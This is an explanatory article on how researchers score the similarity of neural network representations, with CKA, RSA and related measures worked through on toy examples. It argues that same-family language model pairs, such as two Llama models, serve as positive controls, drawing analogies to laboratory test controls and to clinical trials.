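# Same-family model pairs as a positive control for comparing neural network representations

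## How the representations of two networks are compared

Researchers often want to know whether two neural networks, built by different groups and trained on different data, represent the world in the same way. They run both networks on the same inputs, record the internal activity, and compute a similarity score. The score means little on its own because nobody knows in advance what score two similar networks should get. One remedy is to borrow the positive control from laboratory science, a case where the experimenter already knows the effect is present and can check whether the procedure detects it. Researchers use two networks from the same family as the control, such as two sizes of the same language model. They score this pair with the same procedure and compare the unrelated pair's score with the result. How well this works depends on what the scores measure and on several choices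 made in computing them.

### Layers, tokens and activations

A neural network transforms its input in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, whose entries are called activations. The vector of activations that a layer outputs for one input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Each position in the vector is a unit, or neuron, and the number of units is the layer's width. Running n inputs through the network and stacking their vectors at one layer gives a matrix with n rows, one per input, and one column per unit. Every score described below starts from two such matrices, one per network, whose rows stand for the same inputs in the same order.

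Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models and many vision models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the incoming vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and the activations that researchers compare are usually snapshots of it after some layer. A text of T tokens therefore yields T vectors per layer. *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of how language models process different languages, represents the hidden states at every layer as a table with one row per token and one column per vector dimension, including the embedding layer that precedes the first update. If two models use different tokenizers, the same sentence may become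 nine tokens in one and eleven in the other, in which case their vectors cannot be paired one to one.

### Why the coordinates do not line up

Two networks generally can't be compared by simply subtracting one's vector from the other's. The vectors often have different widths, and a vector of 1,024 numbers can't be subtracted from one of 4,096. Even when the widths match, the difference means little, because training starts from random weights and nothing ties unit 17 of one network to unit 17 of another. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which compares language models trained from different random seeds, notes that the same computation may appear in a reordered or rotated set of coordinates. A rotation turns all the input vectors together about the origin, which changes the numbers in the matrix but preserves the distances and angles between inputs.

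One way to compare two networks whose coordinates don't correspond is to fit a map from one network's coordinates to the other's. The alternative is to ignore the coordinates and compare which inputs each network places close together and which it places far apart. Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain recordings, because no one can say which neuron in one animal corresponds to which neuron in another. *Representational geometry* explains that a table of dissimilarities between stimuli removes the need for such a correspondence.

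Comparing two representations requires deciding which differences to ignore. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six kinds of change that a similarity score may ignore: reordering the units, rotating or reflecting the space, multiplying everything by one positive number, adding a constant vector, applying any invertible linear map, and combining such a map with a shift. An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, which can change distances greatly. Some researchers still want a score to ignore it, reasoning that the network's next layer could undo it without changing the output.

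Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a score should ignore rotation and overall scale but be sensitive to all other differences. They proved that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a score that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same value to every full-rank representation, and nearly all representations are full rank. This applies to a model of width 4,096 tested on 1,000 sentences. They also noted that the amount of variation along a direction carries information. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions of variation, and a score that ignores size cannot distinguish a pair that agrees in those from a pair that agrees only in tiny ones.

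### Linear CKA on four inputs

The score they proposed on this basis is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, and its linear version is the usual one. Let X and Y be the two activation matrices, after subtracting from each column its mean over the inputs. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula has a simpler reading. Each network gives a table of dot products between inputs, XXᵀ for one and YYᵀ for the other, in which a large entry means that the network represents two inputs alike. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables: multiply them entry by entry, add up, and divide by the sizes of both. It runs from 0 to 1. The tables have n rows and n columns whatever the widths of the networks, so unequal widths cause no trouble.

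Take three invented networks with two units each, and four inputs. The columns already have mean zero.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | (−3, 6) | (2, 1) |
| dog | (2, −1) | (3, 6) | (−2, 1) |
| car | (−2, 1) | (−3, −6) | (2, −1) |
| truck | (−2, −1) | (3, −6) | (−2, −1) |

Network A's first unit separates animals from vehicles by a wide margin, and its second unit separates the smaller of each kind from the larger by a narrow margin. The dot products of "cat" with itself, "dog", "car" and "truck" are 5, 3, −3 and −5. The other three rows of the table contain the same four numbers in a different order, so the squared entries add up to 4 × (25 + 9 + 9 + 25) = 272.

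Network B's vectors are network A's vectors rotated by 90 degrees and multiplied by three. None of the coordinates match, but each dot product in B is nine times the corresponding one in A, so the "cat" row of B's table is 45, 27, −27, −45. Two tables that differ only by a positive constant factor have a cosine of 1, so the CKA of A and B is 1.

Network C makes the same two distinctions, but size is now the wide axis and kind the narrow one. Its "cat" row is 5, −3, 3, −5. Multiplying this row entry by entry with A's "cat" row gives 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32. The other rows also give 32, for a total of 128. The squared entries of each table sum to 272, so the CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47. A network that only distinguished cat and truck from dog and car would score 0 against A.

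CKA is trusted partly because of a check in the same paper. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional image classifiers of identical design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the highest-scoring layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. Scores based on canonical correlation, which looks for the most correlated directions in two spaces, did so about 15% of the time or less. The gap was much smaller on transformers, where every score did reasonably well. Plain CKA also has a known bias and gives unrelated networks a score above zero when there are few inputs relative to the width.

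### Five other scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also compares tables, but of distances. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses one minus the Pearson correlation of two sentences' vectors as the distance between them. The score is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the two networks' lists of distances, so any change that keeps the order of the distances leaves it unchanged. Rotating a network's vectors preserves Euclidean distances but, strictly speaking, can change correlation distances, because the Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's average over its units, and that average depends on the axes.

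Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection that brings one cloud of points as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining distance. Rotating or reflecting either cloud therefore doesn't change the result, but shifts and overall scale affect it unless the researcher centres and rescales the matrices beforehand. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) pad the narrower matrix with zeros when the networks differ in width, and they report the average correlation between matched units instead of the remaining distance.

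Linear predictivity allows any linear map, not only rotations. It fits the map that best predicts one network's activations from the other's and scores the prediction, preferably on inputs held out from the fit. The score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the predicting network's activations, which makes it the most permissive of the group. It is also asymmetric, so A may predict C better than C predicts A.

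Soft matching (Khosla and Williams, 2023, *Soft Matching Distance*) aligns two networks only by pairing units that respond similarly across the inputs. If the networks differ in width, a unit may split its weight among several partners. The score ignores the order of the units, shifts and overall scale, but it changes under rotation, which mixes units together. Soft matching therefore tests whether single units respond alike, while CKA and RSA test only how the inputs are arranged relative to one another.

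Neighbour overlap, also called the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, is computed by finding the k other inputs closest to each input in each network, then averaging over inputs the share that the two lists have in common. With the usual distances, rotating a representation or changing its overall scale does not affect the score, and neither does any other distortion that preserves the neighbour lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) preferred it to CKA because it may not matter whether two networks agree on the exact distance between an orange and Bill Gates. They had tried CKA before and found only a very weak trend.

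The toy networks show how much results can differ between these definitions. The values below use all four inputs for fitting, Euclidean distances for RSA, matrices rescaled to equal size for Procrustes, and average unit correlation for soft matching.

| Score | A with B (rotated copy) | A with C (weights exchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 |
| RSA | 1 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 0.63 |
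| Linear predictivity | 1 | 1 |
| Soft matching | 0 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |

CKA and soft matching rank the two pairs in opposite order, and neighbour overlap for A and C jumps from 0 to 1 when k goes from one to two. All of these values are correct, but they measure slightly different things. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), whose *ReSi* benchmark includes 24 such scores, observe that there is no general ground truth the scores ought to reflect. How well each score separates one family of models from another has to be tested empirically.

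### The choices behind a single number

Besides defining a score, the researcher must pick the inputs, known as the probe set. Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The vision model got the image and the language model got its caption, so each pair stood in for a shared input. A narrow probe set can only show how networks arrange that range of inputs, and a different set may give a different score for the same two networks.

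Comparing language models also requires reducing the vectors for many tokens to one. A researcher can take the vector at the last token, which in most language models is the only position with access to the whole text, or average over all positions (mean pooling). *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses the last input token to compute linear CKA for all 91 pairs among 14 language models. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) leaves out the prompt and compares the vector at the last of 128 model-generated tokens with the mean over all 128. This choice can affect whether strong alignment appears. Huh and colleagues found strong alignment between language and vision models after mean pooling over a caption, but not at its last token. When they wrapped the caption in a prompt about an image, the last token gave similar trends with slightly lower scores.

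With mean pooling, an average over n tokens varies less as n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the averages of long texts bunch together whatever the texts are about. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that this makes the cosine between averaged vectors depend on text length, and proposes CKA at shared token positions instead. A few units with extreme values can also dominate cosines and distances in transformers, so Huh and colleagues cut off values above the 95th percentile before looking for neighbours. Small steps like this are part of the procedure behind a headline similarity score but are rarely reported with it.

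The next step is to choose which layers to compare. Networks of different depth have no natural layer-by-layer correspondence, and the best match may not be at the end of either network. In *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025), the highest neighbour overlap between the language model Llama3-8B and the large vision transformer ViT-G is between layer 25 of Llama3-8B and layer 36 of ViT-G. The ReSi benchmark avoids searching for the best pair by using the final hidden layer unless otherwise noted. Many other studies score every layer of one network against every layer of the other and reduce the resulting grid to one number.

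The way the layer-pair scores are reduced to one number affects the result. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) points out that averaging over all layer pairs gives even a model compared with itself a score below 1, because its early layers differ from its late ones. Averaging each layer's best match instead gives exactly 1. Huh and colleagues report the maximum over the whole grid. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), which compares models with brain scans, tries every layer and every pooling method and reports the best setting for each model. Taking a maximum in this way biases the score upward. Two networks of 32 and 40 layers have 1,280 layer pairs, and the highest of 1,280 noisy scores will look fairly high even if the networks have nothing in common. The bias is larger for deeper networks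 because they have more pairs.

A cross-family score can be compared with a same-family score only if both are computed with the same probe set, pooling, layer pairing and final summary.

### The Platonic hypothesis and the bare score

Similarity scores between unrelated networks were a fairly technical concern until Huh and colleagues used them to argue for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. In the hypothesis, images and texts are like shadows of the same world, and networks that are large and general enough recover the same picture of that world from either. Huh and colleagues showed that among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were also more alike,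 and that language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models.

Later work has both extended and narrowed the claim. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines the internal directions that most increase a model's tendency to produce a given word or image class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, including those for words left out of the fit. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the convergence seen with global scores such as CKA largely disappears after correcting for chance, while agreement between vision and language models about which items are near neighbours remains.

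In the original paper, the highest neighbour overlap between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues asked whether this score meant strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain, and they left the question open.

Klabunde and colleagues warn in their survey that a score usually doesn't show how similar two representations are, unless they match perfectly or not at all. Even cosine similarity is misleading, since a value of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. The Procrustes distance between two random representations grows with their width, so the same value can mean different things for narrow and wide networks. High similarity scores are just as hard to interpret. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* compares a model's activations for Python programs with its activations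 for the same programs in other languages, and reports an average CKA of 0.65 in CodeLlama-7B and 0.997 in the larger CodeLlama-13B. These two scores don't show whether the larger model really treats the languages as nearly identical or something else raises its score.

Depending on the procedure used to compute it, a similarity score of 0.2 may come from two networks that agree about as well as any two separately trained networks ever do, and a score of 0.7 from two that share very little. Gröger and colleagues call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline". Their baseline is the score that unrelated representations would get, which sets the bottom of the scale but doesn't show how high two networks that really are alike would score.

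## What a positive control shows, and the argument for using a same-family pair

A baseline from unrelated representations is a negative control, a case known to lack the effect, and it shows whether a procedure finds effects where none exist. A positive control is a case known to contain the effect. If a procedure misses the effect there, its negative results elsewhere can't be trusted.

### Controls in a virus test

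The COVID-19 test that the US CDC (2023) supplied to laboratories uses both. It checks a patient's swab for two stretches of the virus's genetic material and one human gene. A machine copies any matching material in repeated cycles, and a dye glows more brightly as the copies build up. Each of the three counts as present if its glow crosses a threshold within 40 cycles.

Laboratory staff run samples of known content alongside the patients' swabs. The positive control is synthetic RNA that should test positive for all three targets. The negative control is water, and a positive result there suggests contamination. Another sample, which contains human cells without the virus, should test positive only for the human gene, showing that genetic material was extracted from the cells. If any of these samples gives the wrong result, the laboratory must discard and repeat the run.

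Even when the positive control works, the result for an individual swab can be unreliable, because someone may have taken the swab badly or it may contain a substance that blocks the copying. CDC therefore has laboratories look for the human gene in each swab. A properly taken swab contains human cells, so if neither the virus nor the human gene shows up, the result is invalid rather than negative. If the virus shows up without the human gene, the positive result stands, because a missing human gene is only a reason to doubt that the test can detect what is in the swab.

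The positive control also does not show how faint a signal the test can detect. CDC says the control is meant to catch "substantial reagent failure", and measured the limit of detection separately by diluting viral RNA and testing 20 samples at each dilution. With one extraction kit, the test for one of the two viral targets succeeded in 20 of 20 samples at about three copies per microlitre, 17 of 20 at one copy, and 9 of 20 at about a third of a copy.

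### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have shown that it does. The international guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2001) calls a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one "assay sensitivity". Patients who skip doses, or who would have recovered anyway, reduce assay sensitivity. For some conditions, including depression and anxiety, even drugs that have shown an effect in many good trials do not regularly beat placebo in new ones.

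One solution is a three-arm trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug, a placebo, or a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial could detect an effective drug, so the new drug's failure is evidence against it. If neither drug beats the placebo, the trial supports no conclusion about the new one.

The guideline applies the same reasoning to claims that a drug is safe. When patients on the drug and patients on placebo have equally few heart attacks, for example, the result is reassuring only if the trial would have detected extra heart attacks had the drug caused them. The FDA advises that such a trial should ordinarily include another drug that causes the side effect being tested for.

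A passed positive control makes a negative result informative, at least for effects of similar size in similar samples. It adds little to the credibility of a positive result, which depends more on the negative control. If the positive control fails, negative results are uninformative, and the effect may still be present in the other samples.

A failure can also mean that the control sample did not contain the effect. Duhem and Quine pointed out that a prediction follows from a hypothesis together with background assumptions, so when the prediction fails, we can't tell by logic alone which of them is wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Experiment in Physics*). This is a much bigger problem for neural networks than for the virus test, because the test's manufacturer put the RNA in the tube, whereas nobody put a known amount of similarity into two language models.

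### The argument in four premises

A comparison of networks can be laid out like a three-arm trial. Representations with their inputs shuffled take the place of the placebo, a same-family pair takes the place of the known drug, and the cross-family pair is the new drug. Suppose the cross-family pair scores low and the same-family pair scores high. The argument from this to a conclusion about the networks has four premises:

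1. The same-family pair really does share much of its representational structure.
2. A sound similarity score would register that structure.
3. The score does register it, under the same procedure that the researcher applied to the cross-family pair.
4. Nothing peculiar to the cross-family pair spoils the measurement there.

It follows that the low cross-family score reflects less shared structure, and not a blind procedure.

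This comparison can show that the cross-family pair shares less than the same-family pair, but not how much it shares. The argument also applies only to low scores. If the cross-family pair scored as high as the same-family pair, the concern would be that the procedure gives every pair a high score.

### One control pair and four cross-family pairs

An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 explicitly uses a same-family pair as a positive control. The author worked alone and had moved from another field about four weeks earlier. They wanted to learn whether a tool trained to interpret one language model's activations might work on another's. The code is public and the models are small, so others can check the numbers without much compute.

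The experiment used six models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters from four families: Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google), Qwen (Alibaba) and Pythia (the research group EleutherAI). The author ran each model on 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and recorded the residual stream at nine evenly spaced depths. Comparing every depth in one model with every depth in the other gives 81 scores for each pair.

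The score was debiased CKA. Plain CKA includes the diagonal of each network's table, where every input meets itself. These entries are large and positive in any network, so they make two tables look more alike than they are. For the toy networks A and C, whose CKA was 128/272, the diagonal supplies 100 of the 128. Debiased CKA first sets the diagonals to zero. If K and L are the two resulting tables for n inputs, it then computes

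H(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + S(K)·S(L) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2 / (n − 2)) · Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ

where S(K) is the sum of all entries in K, and kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of row i in K and L. The last two terms correct for centring. The score is H(K, L) divided by the square root of H(K, K) · H(L, L). For networks A and C it comes to −0.04, compared with 0.47 for plain CKA. Four inputs make for an extreme case, and the correction shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Unrelated representations score about zero on average, so individual scores can be slightly negative.

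The table gives the highest and the mean score for each pair. The last two columns give the Llama pair's score divided by the score of the pair in that row.

| Pair | Relation | Maximum | Mean | Ratio of maxima | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B | same family | 0.914 | 0.605 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | cross-family | 0.222 | 0.112 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Pythia-1.4B | cross-family | 0.208 | 0.053 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
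| Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B | cross-family | 0.184 | 0.100 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Pythia-2.8B | cross-family | 0.181 | 0.052 | 5.0 | 11.6 |

The author describes the same-family scores as "4~9x" higher, but the ratios in the table are 4.1 to 5.0 for the maxima and 5.4 to 11.6 for the means. The upper figure of 9 is therefore too high for the maxima and too low for the means. The same-family scores are still much higher in every comparison.

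The author then shuffled the order of one model's prompts 500 times and recomputed the scores for the cross-family pairs. No shuffled score reached the real one, which gives a p-value below 0.002, about the smallest that 500 shuffles can produce. The cross-family similarity is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test does not show how similar the models are or in what way. Two models whose representations were similar only in separating long prompts from short ones, or computer code from other text, could also pass it.

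A score four or five times higher does not mean four or five times as much shared structure. Suppose each network's table is a mixture, with a fraction a coming from a table common to both networks and the rest from a private one, and suppose that these tables are unrelated to one another and equal in size. The score is then

a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

In this idealised case, two networks with three quarters of their structure in common score 0.9, and two with one third in common score 0.2. The first score is 4.5 times the second but reflects only 2.25 times as much common structure. Real networks may not divide up so neatly, but the example shows that two networks can score 0.2 and still have a good deal in common.

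### Evidence that the relatives are alike

If the only evidence that the two Llama models are alike is their high CKA, then using them to validate CKA is circular, because we would be trusting the score for detecting a similarity we know about only from the score. The sociologist Harry Collins called a similar circle in physics the experimenters' regress. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) explains it, a correct result is one that comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives correct results.

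Physicists often avoid this circularity by testing an instrument on a phenomenon they know from other sources. For example, they can check whether a new type of spectrometer reproduces the Balmer series, a set of hydrogen spectral lines that other instruments have already measured. The equivalent for the Llama models is evidence that they are similar that doesn't depend on CKA.

Some of this evidence comes from how Meta built the two models. They use the same tokenizer, and Meta made both partly from larger Llama models. Anyone can establish these facts without computing a similarity score, but how much similarity they cause has to be measured. What the networks can do is more direct evidence. In the same forum experiment, linear bridges carried text classifiers from one Llama model to the other with far less loss than from Gemma to Qwen. The bridges use the same activations as CKA, so the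 two tests are not fully independent, but they could have given different results.

The two models in a positive control must also be alike in the way the comparison is meant to detect. In the virus test, a tube of human cells gives a positive result for the human gene, but this doesn't show that the test can detect the virus. The Llama pair's highest score, 0.914, has a similar problem. It occurs at layer 0 of both models, where each model has only looked up a vector for each token. The author takes this layer to reflect the input before any computation, and attributes the high score to the shared tokenizer.

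Two models that share a tokenizer could score high at this stage even without any training. In a wide network with random starting weights, different tokens have nearly orthogonal vectors, while two occurrences of the same token have identical vectors. Two such networks would therefore largely match in which texts they represent as similar, because in both the similarity would depend on shared tokens. A researcher who wants to know whether networks learn the same representation of the world needs a control pair whose similarity comes from more than a shared vocabulary.

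There are signs that the Llama pair does. The final layers of the two models score 0.886, and using this value instead of 0.914 barely changes the ratios, which become 4.0 to 4.9. The author suspects the tokenizer here too, because the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token and both models choose from the same vocabulary. The mean is harder to attribute to the tokenizer. If it covers all 81 pairs of depths, the 79 pairs left after removing the layer 0 and final-layer scores still average 0.60, though many of them compare an early layer with a late one. Some of this similarity may also come from the shared vocabulary, because the residual stream carries the token vectors forward. The forum experiment did not score the same two architectures with random weights, which would have shown how much similarity the shared tokenizer produces without learning.

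### Scores that miss likeness and scores that find it everywhere

A badly chosen score may miss the similarity between two related models. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split activations into separate features, examined nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. Networks of the same design that learn the same task have activations that differ by what looks like a random rotation. A unit-by-unit comparison would therefore find almost no similarity, even though the networks compute the same function. Testing the procedure on such a pair would reveal this fault before anyone drew conclusions from a cross-family score.

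A score that is high for every pair of networks passes every positive control, so only a negative control can reveal this fault. Kornblith and colleagues proved that scores unchanged by any invertible linear map have this fault when the networks are sufficiently wide.

Shuffled inputs are the usual negative control, but untrained networks can reveal a different problem, which is high similarity between networks that have learned nothing. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen2 with FLAN-T5, a Google model whose encoder reads text in both directions. The trained networks had a CKA of 0.013 to 0.015 at the middle layers, but when both networks had random weights, the CKA was 0.81 to 0.82. The untrained networks also looked more alike than the trained ones under Procrustes alignment.

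The score of 0.8 there did not come from anything the networks had learned. If a same-family pair scored 0.9 under that procedure, a researcher would need to check the same pair untrained before taking the score as evidence of shared learning. The result covers a single pair of models, the only one with a full set of untrained comparisons, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Among the study's three models that read text from left to right only, trained pairs scored between 0.16 and 0.42 at the middle layers, a range that includes the forum experiment's cross-family maxima.

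### The same procedure, and more than one control

Taking the same-family score from another paper resembles a shortcut discussed in the FDA guideline, in which a trial has no placebo arm and relies on earlier trials to show that the known drug works. The guideline allows this only if similar past trials regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, and the new trial closely follows them in design and conduct. A CKA score from another paper rarely meets the second condition, because computing CKA involves so many choices.

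The forum experiment mostly avoids this problem by scoring all five pairs with the same prompts, depths and formula. The exception is layer 0, which gives the Llama pair its maximum but was left out of the author's permutation test on the cross-family maxima. Reporting both the maximum and the mean also helps, since either one alone might have favoured the Llama pair. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* related the similarity of models to how they behave together, and its trends held across two ways of summarising the layer scores and four variants of CKA.

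The larger weakness is having only one control pair. If a procedure misses a fraction f of pairs that really are alike, its chance of passing k independent controls is (1 − f)ᵏ. At the usual 95% confidence level, passing one control rules out only values of f above 0.95. Passing ten rules out values above 0.26, and ruling out values above 0.05 takes 59. The calculation treats the control pairs as random draws from all pairs that are alike, which no real set of models would be, but it shows how little a single success establishes about the miss rate. CDC, by comparison, required the virus test to succeed in at least 19 of 20 samples before accepting a concentration as detectable.

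A single control pair also cannot show whether its score is typical. The FDA guideline treats an unusually high or low result for the known drug as a warning that something about the trial was different. If other same-family pairs scored between 0.85 and 0.95, the Llama pair's 0.914 would be typical, but if they scored between 0.3 and 0.95, the choice of that pair would have determined most of the gap. Close relatives can only show that the procedure detects strong similarity, so some of the controls should be weaker relatives, which would serve the same purpose as the diluted samples in the virus test.

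### What can go wrong only in the cross-family pair

The weakest premise is that nothing specific to the cross-family pair interferes with the measurement. Random assignment makes the groups of patients in a three-arm drug trial comparable, but nothing similar makes the pair of Gemma and Qwen comparable to a pair of Llama models. Gemma and Qwen differ from each other in training data, architecture and tokenizer, and any of these differences might interfere with the measurement as well as make the representations less similar.

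An instrument can work perfectly on a known case and still fail to detect a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a particle physics experiment whose original design recorded an event only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Charged-current events, which the physicists already knew about, produce muons, but the neutral-current events they later wanted to find do not. The detector would have passed any check that used charged currents and still have missed every neutral current.

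Scientists argued about this kind of gap in the dispute over gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected the waves, but six other experiments found none. His critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them, which gave their negative results a positive control. Weber's method of analysis failed to detect such pulses. Collins points out that this need not have settled the matter, because one could still dispute whether an artificial pulse behaves like a gravitational wave.

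Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, replies in its notes that the artificial signal is plainly adequate in most experiments, and that where this is doubtful, physicists work hard to establish that it is. Weber's critics did some of this work. When he suggested that real pulses might be longer than expected, they searched for long pulses and reanalysed their data with his method, and still found nothing.

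For language models, the control may be inadequate because it can't detect problems caused by different tokenizers. The two Llama models split every prompt into the same tokens, so their activations always correspond to the same pieces of text. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and Qwen's has 151,936, and the forum author found only 83,499 strings that occur in both. If a procedure uses the vector at the last token, Gemma's and Qwen's vectors may come from different pieces of text. If it cuts off long prompts after a fixed number of tokens, Gemma and Qwen will process different amounts of text. Such mismatches would tend to lower the cross-family score without affecting the Llama pair's score.

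The choice of prompts may matter too. The two pairs that include a Pythia model have means of 0.053 and 0.052, about half those of the other two cross-family pairs. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, the source of the test prompts, so Pythia may have seen these texts in training. Its lower scores might have nothing to do with this, as Pythia is also older and differs from the other models in many ways. But the Llama control could not detect an effect of that exposure.

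Clinical laboratories handle the equivalent problem by putting the control inside the sample. MLO's *Process controls*, an article for laboratory staff, recommends dividing a patient's sample in two and adding a known positive to one half. If the test then misses the known positive, something in that patient's sample is blocking the test, even if the separate positive control worked. A researcher could do something similar by running one model on the same prompts twice, with the words split into smaller tokens than usual the second time. The model's weights would be the same in both runs, so any drop in the score would come from the different tokens. This is a rough test, because part of the drop might occur only because the model was rarely trained on words split in unusual ways.

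Another approach is to compare models only at the last input token, as *Convergence Without Understanding* does. This removes the need to match earlier tokens, although the last token itself may still differ between models.

A better control would be a same-family pair with different tokenizers. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) comes close with the Goldfish models, each trained on a single language. Models trained on the same amount of data have identical architectures, but their vocabularies and training texts do not overlap. The study computes linear CKA between models on translated sentences for 36 language pairs, then shuffles the sentences on one side and compares the two scores. A clear gap between the scores shows that the procedure can find a correspondence across tokenizers. The Goldfish models are still not a proper positive control, because the study is itself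 a test of whether models of different languages represent meaning alike.

The most useful pair would be two models with the same architecture, language and training data but different tokenizers. If that pair scored about 0.9, the difference in tokenizers could hardly explain a cross-family score of 0.2. If it scored 0.3, the difference in tokenizers might explain most of the gap.

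## What "same family" can mean

A same-family pair can serve as a control only if we know how the two models are related, and we can't tell that from the family name. Two models called Llama may contain the same language model with identical weights, or they may have started from different random weights and been trained on different text. The table lists six common relations, roughly from closest to most distant.

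| Relation | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model and its quantised or fine-tuned copy | Architecture, tokenizer and slightly altered weights | Llama 2 7B and CodeLlama 7B |
| A model and one pruned or distilled from it | Some of the weights, or outputs used as training targets | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B |
| Same recipe, another seed | Architecture, tokenizer, data and training method | Two runs of Pythia-160M |
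| Same recipe, another size | Tokenizer, data and training method | Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B |
| Successive generations from one developer | Usually the general design, sometimes much more | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B |
| Same architecture, other data | Architecture, sometimes the tokenizer | Llama 2 7B and Amber 7B |

The largest break in this order comes after pruned and distilled models. In pairs up to that point, one model got weights or training targets from the other, or both got them from a common ancestor, so their similarity is at least partly inherited. In later pairs, each model normally started from its own random weights, so any similarity comes from convergence, meaning that separate training runs arrived at similar representations. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a claim about convergence.

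### Copies and fine-tuned versions

Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer bits, which changes each weight slightly. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, for example, covers quantised versions of the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 instruct models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on narrower data. Developers often release a base model, trained only to predict text, together with an instruct model fine-tuned from it to follow instructions.

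In these pairs the coordinates still correspond, because unit 17 of the copy began as unit 17 of the original and further training changes it only gradually. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this correspondence to test whether two models share an origin. The test pairs each hidden unit in a layer of one model with a different unit in the other, making the incoming weights of paired units as similar as possible. It then checks whether paired units have the same positions. If the two models started from separate random weights, the pairing is a random shuffle, so the test can give an exact probability for the agreement it finds.

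The test was applied to 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, and it detected all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, an increase of over a third.

Shared weights do not guarantee similar behaviour, though. CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on computer code. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's next-token predictions are closer to those of Llama 1 and Amber than to CodeLlama's, although Llama 1 and Amber each started from their own random weights.

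Fine-tuning seems to change internal representations fairly little. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared twelve models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, a base and an instruct version from each of six releases. Each model read short passages that evoke 21 emotional states, including "hopeful", "hostile" and "neutral". For each emotion, Jeong averaged the activations at the last token of its passages and subtracted the mean over all emotions. The cosine similarities between all pairs of the resulting vectors give 210 values per model, and the score for two models is the rank correlation between their lists, a form of RSA. In every release except Gemma-3 1B, the base and instruct versions scored between 0.918 and 0.985. These five scores average 0.95, although Jeong's text gives 0.927.

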